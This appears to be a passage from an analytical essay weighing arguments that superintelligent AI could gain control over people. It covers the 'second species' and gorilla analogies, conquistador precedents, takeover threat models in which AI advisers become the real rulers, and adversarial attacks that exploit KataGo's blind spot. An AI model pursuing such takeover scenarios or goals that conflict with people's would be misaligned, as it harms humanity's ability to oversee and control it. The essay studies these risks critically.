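Deutsch's argument also has trouble explaining why existing minds differ so much. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could install the right program. If so, universal hardware guarantees little, since apes have it and don't do physics. The program makes the difference, and a better program than the human one might exist. Deutsch would reply that the ability to explain things is itself universal, and that people already have it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers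 and AI* pointed out that this claim would be hard to check, because people cannot list ideas that no person can have.

Another commenter there distinguished understanding something from being able to carry out each step. A young child could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic correctly without knowing why anyone would want to. An adult might likewise be able to check every line of an AI system's design for a new machine and still not know what the machine is for.

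Universality is a strong objection to the view that a superintelligence would have thoughts people could never follow, however long they had. But the argument about control depends only on the superintelligence having a lead that people cannot make up in time.

### Intelligence with many dimensions

A different objection is that "more intelligent than people" may not mean anything definite. Kelly denies that intelligence is a single scale with animals at the bottom, people above them and AI about to pass people. Squirrels remember where they have buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He doubts that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He also expects that a mind built to do everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He observes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine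 beats an average person at everything that person does.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, state the objection more precisely. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by how well a system achieves goals across environments, but they see no natural way to decide how much each goal or environment should count. One scoring method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally reasonable method gives a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one field. They think future AI is much more likely to have this mixture than to outdo people at nearly everything.

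Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares accept much of this objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite Ernest Davis's *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* as an example of it, and agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more computing power may not always produce more intelligence, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But they reply that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet people still far outdo chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

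Their reply refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If one system does better than another on every task anyone cares about, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks, so nobody has to choose a scale. The argument about control doesn't even require superiority at every task, because a system that excelled at science, strategy and persuasion could be dangerous even if it were very bad at folding laundry. It could also make up for some weaknesses by using specialist programs, as people do with calculators.

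Chilson and Schwitzgebel's version is a more serious problem for the argument, because it blocks an inference on which the argument often relies. If abilities in different fields are only loosely connected, a superhuman score in mathematics tells us little about persuasion. They add that sceptics cannot use one absurd mistake to show that a system lacks high general ability. People fall for optical illusions, but that doesn't show that they are stupid. Evidence about AI therefore has to come from the particular fields that matter. MIRI has less reason to disagree than one might expect, because it predicts an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses in weak AI systems and expects the weaknesses to disappear only in strong ones.

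### A calculator, a company and a Go program

A calculator beats any individual at arithmetic, but enough people working together can do what it does. Barak and Edelman recall that NASA employed human computers for its space missions until the 1960s. Faster machines easily pass the numbers test, because even all of humanity couldn't keep up with them. Eight billion people each doing one multiplication a minute would need about two hours to match one second's work by a chip that does a trillion a second, and about 7,500 years to match a year's work. So a difference in kind already exists in arithmetic, and nobody has lost control of anything because of it. A calculator has no goals, and arithmetic alone gives it no way of acting on the world.

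A large company also looks different in kind from one person. No individual could design and build an airliner in a lifetime, and specialisation gives groups abilities that none of their members had. But a company's advantage comes from numbers, so enough other people can match it. Companies also don't reliably win contests, even against smaller rivals, and they can be slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop owned by the retailer Target. An employee can react as quickly as any other person, but the company worked out the shop's procedures months or years earlier.

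KataGo seems to clearly pass the contest test, at least within Go, but a program that plays Go poorly can beat it. No professional expects to beat KataGo without a handicap. A person could in principle work through its calculations by hand, but would not finish a single move in a lifetime. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to exploit KataGo. The program won more than 77 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, though amateurs easily beat the program.

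The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. FAR.AI, a research institute, reports in *Beyond the Board* that human amateurs have learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs. Elo ratings predict results from a single number for each player, but no set of such numbers could predict all three results here, because KataGo normally beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

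KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved versions, along with two defences of their own. In the first, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. In the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's original type of neural network, which analyses the board in small patches. KataGo's developer had suspected that analysing the board this way caused it to misjudge large rings. They trained a new attacker against each program. The search column gives how many search steps the program takes before each move. KataGo can play at a superhuman level with about 64.

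| Program attacked | Search per move | Games won by the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Against the December 2023 version, the attacker's success fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 steps, according to *Beyond the Board*. Each defended program also beat the attackers it had trained against. But new attackers kept finding variations on the ring that people would have handled easily, and they often needed only a fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play. A program that practises only against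 itself may never encounter such a strange strategy.

The May 2024 version is the most recent one they attacked. In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, reportedly said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately muddled moves. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reports this, is a user's post on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and includes no game records, so it is weak evidence that the latest programs still have the flaw.

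KataGo therefore passes the contest test against opponents who try to play good Go, but fails it against some who play badly by ordinary standards in ways that exploit its blind spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reasonably say that this does not make it a poor player. But an opponent looks for the situations a player handles worst, and excellent average play gives no protection in those situations. A more capable AI system might have similar blind spots that people could exploit. However, finding KataGo's took a great deal of practice against a fixed copy, which could not change its play between games or refuse to keep playing.

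## Arguments from evolution, apes and conquest

Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so many writers look for earlier cases in which one party's mental advantage gave it control over another. They most often choose humans and other apes, natural selection and human design, and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. For each case, they identify a property that AI would share with it and infer from that property what AI would do.

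| Source case | Shared property | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans and other apes | One party is much more intelligent than the other | The more intelligent party decides what happens to both |
| Natural selection and human design | A slow optimiser produces a much faster one | The faster one soon does things the slower one never could, for purposes of its own |
| The conquistadors and the states they defeated | A small party has somewhat better technology and strategy | It can take over a far larger one |

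### Humans and other apes

Gorillas are stronger than people, and few people wish them harm, but their survival now depends mainly on what people do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more general version, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and their goals do not include obeying people, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

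The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shortens the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He likes it as an aid to intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic". One weakness is that the premise assumes AGIs would be more powerful than humans. Someone who accepts only that AI will be more intelligent than people still needs a reason to think it will be more powerful, and the comparison with apes provides one only if humans gained their power over apes through intelligence.

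The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that humans owe most of their success to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people copy one another so well that useful techniques accumulate over generations, until a group knows far more than any of its members could have worked out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived. The explorers ate a local plant, nardoo, but did not know how to prepare it properly. On this view, a person without other people's knowledge is not much more powerful than a chimpanzee. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, therefore objects that a system could surpass any individual human in intelligence without coming close to the power of humanity.

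*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested a version of the cultural explanation. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, the children should be ahead mainly on social tasks. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees and orangutans in sanctuaries and a care centre, and to German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years from starting school. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

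| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Physical tasks, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution (a social task) | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick (a physical task) | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The results fit the cultural explanation well, but much of the gap in social scores comes from the copying task, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the score. Without it, the children would score about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49 per cent, which reduces the gap from 38 points to 20. The children also did better at three of the four physical tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human skill might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

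The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the apes had to learn from a different species. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and watched another human, while the apes were alone and confined. Apes learn from other apes, and wild groups have their own traditions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences applied to the physical tasks too, and that the children were shyer with the experimenters than the apes. They agreed that apes learn socially, but said that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way while children copy the exact method. The copying task may therefore measure a preference as well as an ability. Haun (2016) still thought that ape demonstrators might reveal more similarity between apes and children.

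The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If the tests hardly separate ravens from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two think equally well about physical things. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compared fairly mature apes with humans whose brains were still growing.

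Culture and individual intelligence may be hard to separate. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of two species and found that Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Borneans. This fits the idea that selection for learning from others also improves an animal's ability to learn alone. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* adds that culture has shaped human genes for about ten thousand generations, so a trait that now distinguishes people need not be what first set them apart.

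If Henrich is right anyway, the second species argument loses its simplest form, in which a single system takes control because it is cleverer than a single person. But AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, start with access to human culture, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Developers can also copy what one system has learned into thousands of others, which human teachers can't do with their students, so a population of AI systems might accumulate knowledge faster than people. However, people could also use much of that knowledge, whereas chimpanzees can't use human science. Under the cultural explanation, the danger depends on whether AI systems and people go on sharing what they know, and we can't infer that from the history of apes.

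### Drives, dependence and other relations between species

Humans harm other apes largely because humans want food, land and a good life for their children. Natural selection gave people those wants, and a machine need not have any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker has accused people who fear an AI takeover of projecting the psychology of dominant males onto machines. Supporters of the second species argument can reply with Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. That is a fair reply, but the conclusion then rests on the thesis, and the comparison with gorillas adds little support.

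Pinker's objection also removes some grounds for comfort, because the sympathy that partly motivates people to protect gorillas is an evolved trait too. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that AI might nevertheless acquire something like human morality through convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages develop similar traits because they face similar problems. Moral norms help intelligent social beings cooperate and survive, so other such beings might develop them too. The paper makes this conditional on AI evolving in a way relevantly similar to how humans did. That condition is demanding, because humans evolved morality in small groups whose members needed each other's help to raise children.

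*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a different source of good behaviour. While AI systems depend on people to restore them after a shock, selection can favour systems that benefit people, because thriving people are better able to restore them. But if the human population declines, it can restore fewer systems, which weakens selection for good behaviour and may speed up the decline. AI systems might also come to need people less. Humans never depended on gorillas in this way, so the gorilla comparison may be too pessimistic about the near future. It fits better if AI systems can eventually maintain themselves.

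Species that differ in intelligence can relate to each other in many ways. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* discusses Bostrom's fable of sparrows that plan to raise an owl as their servant, and notes that some species live in mutualism, where each provides something the other needs. Less intelligent species also don't always lose when they compete with people. Rats live in most cities despite centuries of traps and poison, because they breed fast and hide well.

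*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) questions whether human dominance is a success. It argues that a powerful general ability to solve problems, used in an open-ended physical world, also tends to create risks to a species' existence. If so, intelligence may bring great power that doesn't last, but a powerful species could still destroy a weaker one before dying out itself.

### Natural selection and human design

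Yudkowsky's argument in *The First World Takeover* (2008) begins before life existed. For billions of years, he wrote, stars formed and burned out, but a long-lived star did not pass its features on to other stars. Anything complicated could arise only by accident. Then a molecule appeared that made copies of itself. Some copies were better at copying than others, and their descendants spread across the Earth. He described human intelligence as a later break of the same kind. Engineers work far faster than natural selection and have built things, such as rockets, that it never produced.

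Yudkowsky inferred that AI could be a further break. Human developers would be the slower process that creates the faster one, as natural selection was. Human evolution also seems to support the possibility of a sudden jump, because humans became dominant very quickly by evolutionary standards although their brains are only about three times the size of other great apes'.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the jump in his essay "Takeoff speeds", which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. Evolution did not mainly select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, because these hardly affect a chimpanzee's success. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them may therefore have gone unused for millions of years. If a breeder selects dogs for their coats for a century and then begins selecting for speed, the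 dogs will get faster very quickly, because nobody has yet taken the easy gains. A breeder who had wanted speed from the start would have seen steadier progress. AI developers resemble the second breeder to the extent that they have always been trying to build useful systems, so Christiano expects them to find the easy gains early.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought it obvious that simple changes separated chimpanzees from humans. The commenter asked whether AI developers would overlook changes of that kind, but doubted that the answer would reveal much about the speed of AI progress. Developers might overlook them, because they improve what customers pay for and what benchmarks measure, and the ability that matters most could be something else.

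Christiano's objection is about how suddenly AI will improve. The passage that opens a long exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano shows that his essay places the main disagreement in the period before superintelligence arrives. The objection does not affect the claim that AI will end up far ahead, which is all the argument's first premise requires.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human jump differently. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities during training, after which its good behaviour may no longer hold.) Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but before culture almost all of it died with them. Culture removed that bottleneck by letting people pass on what they learned. Pope argues that AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove, since developers already train systems directly on accumulated knowledge.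 This is a strong reason not to expect a jump in AI from the same cause, though it can't rule out a jump from another, such as AI systems improving AI.

Writers on AI risk also use evolution as a precedent for misalignment, as in MIRI's example of human appetite and junk food. Pope replies that brains learn from rewards throughout life, so an ancient forager and a modern shopper are like two systems trained in different environments, rather than one system moved between them. Pope therefore finds it unsurprising that they behave differently. This reply is right if the trained system is the brain. But if it is the genome, then selection shaped it largely in one environment and it now builds people in another, which is closer to what MIRI has in mind.

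The comparison is weakest on control. Natural selection has no foresight, and it included no means of inspecting early humans, detecting that they were inventing contraception and changing course. Human developers can test a system before they release it and withdraw it if they dislike the results. They may fail at this, but natural selection's failure is poor evidence that they will, because it involved no attempt at control.

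### Small groups of conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small party can sometimes win without a huge advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his allies captured the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were richer and sometimes had more cannons.

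Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He also credits the conquerors with better strategy and diplomacy. They knew when they could break a promise and how to win over local groups, while their opponents often misjudged them. They won even though they were also fighting each other, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

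Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had more experience than the people they conquered, but he does not believe they were more intelligent. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. No AI system would have experience of taking over the world, so he suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. This is plausible, but the conquests are not evidence for it, because none of them was a test of what greater intelligence can achieve. They also don't support the argument's third premise, that superhuman AI would differ in kind from human ability. If a modest advantage was enough for Cortés, a system only somewhat better than people might be dangerous too.

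The small number of Spaniards is also misleading. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of his army. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial but finds this worrying too. He imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers become the real rulers. Something similar happened to Cortés's allies when the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

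Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected in the comments that the main cause was disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which helped start a civil war. It also ravaged the Aztecs before Cortés's final victory. Europeans had some immunity, and Barnett noted that they conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, when they no longer had that advantage and needed quinine against malaria. He concluded that anyone who wants a lesson about AI from these conquests should think about engineered pandemics.

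Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He added that even if it reduced the Americans' strength by 90 per cent, a force that had seemed able to defeat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have defeated one 1,000 times its size, which is remarkable. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people becomes less than a tenth as strong, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo thought the death toll at the time was nearer half, and pointed out that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found major allies before smallpox arrived.

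Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His point about the order of events is convincing for the early part of Cortés's campaign, but less so for Pizarro, who arrived just after the civil war that the epidemic had helped to cause.

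Kokotajlo argues that three such conquerors from one small region can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not fail often. But Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The famous conquests show that a small force can sometimes win, but estimating how often requires counting failed expeditions like his as well.

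### When to trust an analogy

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the use of such precedents. Hanson compared the arrival of AI with earlier increases in the rate of economic growth. He estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another increase of similar proportions would make the economy double within weeks.

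Yudkowsky regarded such comparisons as surface analogies. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson replied that he was using an abstraction, which leaves out most details and keeps the ones that matter for a purpose. To judge how hard a hammer hits, for example, someone can consider its length and weight and ignore its colour. Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that putting brains, farming, industry and AI in one category already assumes most of Hanson's conclusion. He wanted to reason instead about what causes each change. Hanson objected that new theories about causes are easy to invent, and that people should test their concepts on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones.

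Hanson's advice is sound, but three growth rates are very little data for testing a pattern. Yudkowsky said that nobody could have predicted the first self-copying molecule by comparing it with earlier events. If such breaks have no useful precedents, then the rise of humans, which he cites as a precedent for AI, may not be a useful one.

In 2024 Barnett extended his criticism from the conquistadors to most analogies about AI risk. He listed comparisons that prominent people had made, including to aliens, octopuses, nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. He accepted that analogies can help explain an idea, but objected that people treat them as arguments and choose them for the impression they create. For example, he asked why one speaker had compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming when young but attack its owner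 as an adult, and not to raising a golden retriever.

Dogs are a reasonable comparison in one respect, since people bred them to live with humans much as developers shape AI systems to work with humans. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees at physical tasks but better at social ones. But nobody has bred a dog that is better than its owner at science or strategy, so dogs can't show whether such shaping would still work on a more capable creature. The chimpanzee comparison has the same fault, because a chimpanzee that attacks its owner wins by strength rather than intelligence.

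Barnett allowed that an analogy can support an argument if someone collects all the relevant cases, including the unwelcome ones, and works out how often each outcome occurred. Otherwise he wanted people to argue directly about AI. He expected people to build AI systems to fill human roles, train them on human data and select them for good behaviour, which he called a straightforward extension of current trends. One reader replied that such extrapolation is also informal reasoning and no easier to justify than a comparison with other minds. This is true, but Barnett's approach has an advantage over arguments about gorillas because people can check a claim about how developers train and select AI systems against what developers do.

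### The argument without precedents

The precedents are best defended as evidence of what is possible. *Analogy bank for AI safety* points out that a simple analogy is useful mainly for arguing that some property exists at all. Cigarettes, for instance, are enough to answer someone who doubts that a technology can do more harm than good. Similarly, the case of humans and other apes shows that a species can gain control over the fate of its close relatives without a brain of a wholly different design. Evolution shows that one optimiser can produce another that outpaces it and pursues other ends, and the conquests show that a party can win without starting with most of the resources. A single case is enough to refute the claim that such an outcome is impossible, but none of these cases shows how likely the outcome is with AI.

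Defenders can also leave out the precedents. *AGI safety from first principles* ends by restating the second species argument in steps that do not mention animals:

1. People will build AI systems much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want.
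4. Such agents would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

In Ngo's argument, the last step depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can understand and constrain the systems, and how well they cooperate. Those conditions are easy to miss in the gorilla version, since gorillas could do none of these things.

People who worry about AI already argue in this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks their reasoning into chains of steps, including two that don't rely on comparisons with apes or conquest. In one, found six times among four speakers, AI surpasses human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and humans therefore cannot control it. In the other, which is more common, with 14 instances among 12 speakers, a capable AI system pursues goals that have no place for humans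 and displaces them.

The restated argument loses its only real example of greater intelligence leading to control over the whole world. If Henrich is right, the example never quite fit, because humans gained control through shared knowledge as well as intelligence. Supporters must instead show how an AI system would turn ability into power in particular fields, against people who can watch it, restrict it and use AI systems of their own. That is harder than comparing humans with gorillas, but it gives critics definite claims to test.

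## Science and technology

Science offers the strongest support for the second premise, that superhuman abilities bring far greater control over outcomes. Sceptics object that discovery takes experiments, materials and permission as well as thought, and that even a brilliant reasoner has to wait for these.

### Learning about a universe from a few pictures

In 2008 Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story about how much a careful mind could learn from very little data. In a world where people as gifted as Einstein are common, stars begin to change brightness, one each second. After about a month and a half, the changes have transmitted a grid of 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte. Physicists and cryptographers study the grid for years and develop theories of a universe outside their own that could have produced it. The beings in that universe think so slowly that hardly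 any time has passed for them. People eventually learn enough to get the beings to mix chemicals for them, which gives them tools in the outer universe.

The people in the story stand for a fast AI system and the beings outside stand for its developers. Yudkowsky also wrote that an ideal reasoner watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". It might still favour Newton's theory, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's.

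The blogger titotal quotes this passage in a 2023 essay and argues that the footage could not single out relativity, because simpler explanations fit it equally well. A short calculation supports the objection. As an apple falls one metre, gravity grows stronger by about one part in three million, because the apple is slightly closer to the centre of the Earth. This shifts the apple by about 50 billionths of a metre compared with a fall under constant gravity. If the camera covers that metre with 1,000 pixels, the shift is about one twenty-thousandth of a pixel. The footage therefore can't distinguish Newton's law from constant acceleration, and relativity's corrections are smaller still.

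Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that a short computer program, perhaps under a kilobyte, could encode general relativity, and that a few images contain far more data than that. A reasoner that considered every short program would have relativity on its list. This may be all that Yudkowsky claimed, but such a list is of little use without data to eliminate the wrong candidates, and most of the data in a picture of an apple concern the apple, the grass and the light. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias argued similarly that an AI could not deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since any number of alien species might have filmed the same rock, but the commenter still wouldn't have risked the experiment.

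A reader supported the story by citing a program that had found conservation laws in measurements of a physical system. Yudkowsky himself rejected this example as mostly a rigged demonstration, because the program's designers had told it to look for such laws and had picked a system where the search would succeed.

The story is more convincing about data that people have but have not fully used. A real AI system starts with much of the scientific literature. How far it could get depends on how many scientific problems need more thought rather than more data.

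### Thinking time and waiting time

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested treating this as a question in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once the planes run out. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, he proposed asking in the same way what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), listed five factors:

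- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- the need for data, which is severe in particle physics
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them hard for anyone to predict
- constraints from people, such as laws, clinical trials and habits
- the laws of physics

A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how much the waiting matters. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and a system thinks s times faster than people, then:

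overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10.0 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 99 times |

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total time by about half, and another hundredfold gain saves almost nothing more. MIRI's nation of fast scientists would therefore still need about half as long as ordinary people to finish such a project.

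The formula assumes that a faster thinker still runs the same experiments, but a better thinker might run fewer. If the system in the 50 per cent row thinks 100 times faster and also skips four experiments out of five, the project goes 9.5 times faster. If robots then run the remaining experiments ten times faster, the project goes about 67 times faster. Choosing experiments better can therefore speed up a project much more than thinking faster does.

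Amodei expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a roughly tenfold speed-up, which is what the formula gives when nine tenths of the work is thinking. But he expected the other factors to limit the effect of further gains in intelligence. His critics ask how he can be confident that a much more intelligent system would find no way round them. That objection is fair for laboratory work, since robots and better instruments could shorten much of it. It is less persuasive for a trial that has to follow patients for five years, unless the system can find an early sign that reliably predicts how they will fare. People would need data from long trials to trust such a sign.

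### AI that improves AI

Gains in AI research could matter more than gains in any other science, because better AI would help with biology, persuasion and moneymaking at the same time. Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI being used to build better AI, and Bostrom's growth equation includes the same feedback when a system works on itself.

The total gain from this feedback depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose an improvement of one unit lets a system find r more units, which lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total comes to 1 ÷ (1 − r). An r of 0.5 doubles the original improvement, and an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something brings r below 1.

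Waiting for experiments can weaken the feedback in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time on expensive computers. If they spend half their time waiting for these runs, doubling the speed of thought makes research 1.33 times as fast. A second doubling raises that to 1.6 and a third to 1.78, but it always stays below 2. The feedback continues only if the system also finds ways to shorten the runs or learn more from each one.

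Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes up much of the computation in training AI models. The textbook method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n grids. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that in October 2026 an OpenAI model produced methods whose work grows at a rate arbitrarily close to n^2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, so the saving looks like a factor of a thousand.

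However, the exponent describes only how the work grows as the problem gets larger. A method with a better exponent can have such a large fixed overhead that it is slower at every size anyone uses. This happened with another AI result that month. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that an algorithm from Anthropic for the logic puzzle 3-SAT beats trying every possibility only when the puzzle has more than 10^10,000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made a smaller but more definite gain in 2025, when it found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49.

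OpenAI claimed in November that no exact method can have an exponent below 2.25. If this is right, even a superintelligence could not improve on that growth rate, and faster training would have to come from other improvements. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim.

### Mathematics in 2026

Extra thinking should help most in mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. A computer can also check a proof written in a language such as Lean, which breaks an argument into steps simple enough to verify mechanically. An AI system that can write its proofs in Lean can therefore check its own work, which few sciences allow.

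OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says that its AI generated the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but OpenAI's account made the model's lead over human mathematicians look larger than it was.

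A much bigger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group settles one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent of what it attempted. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate it.

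By late November, only about 42 per cent of the main results had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the rest to be right or repairable and some to contain serious errors. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign, and it revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and that only one had been formally verified.

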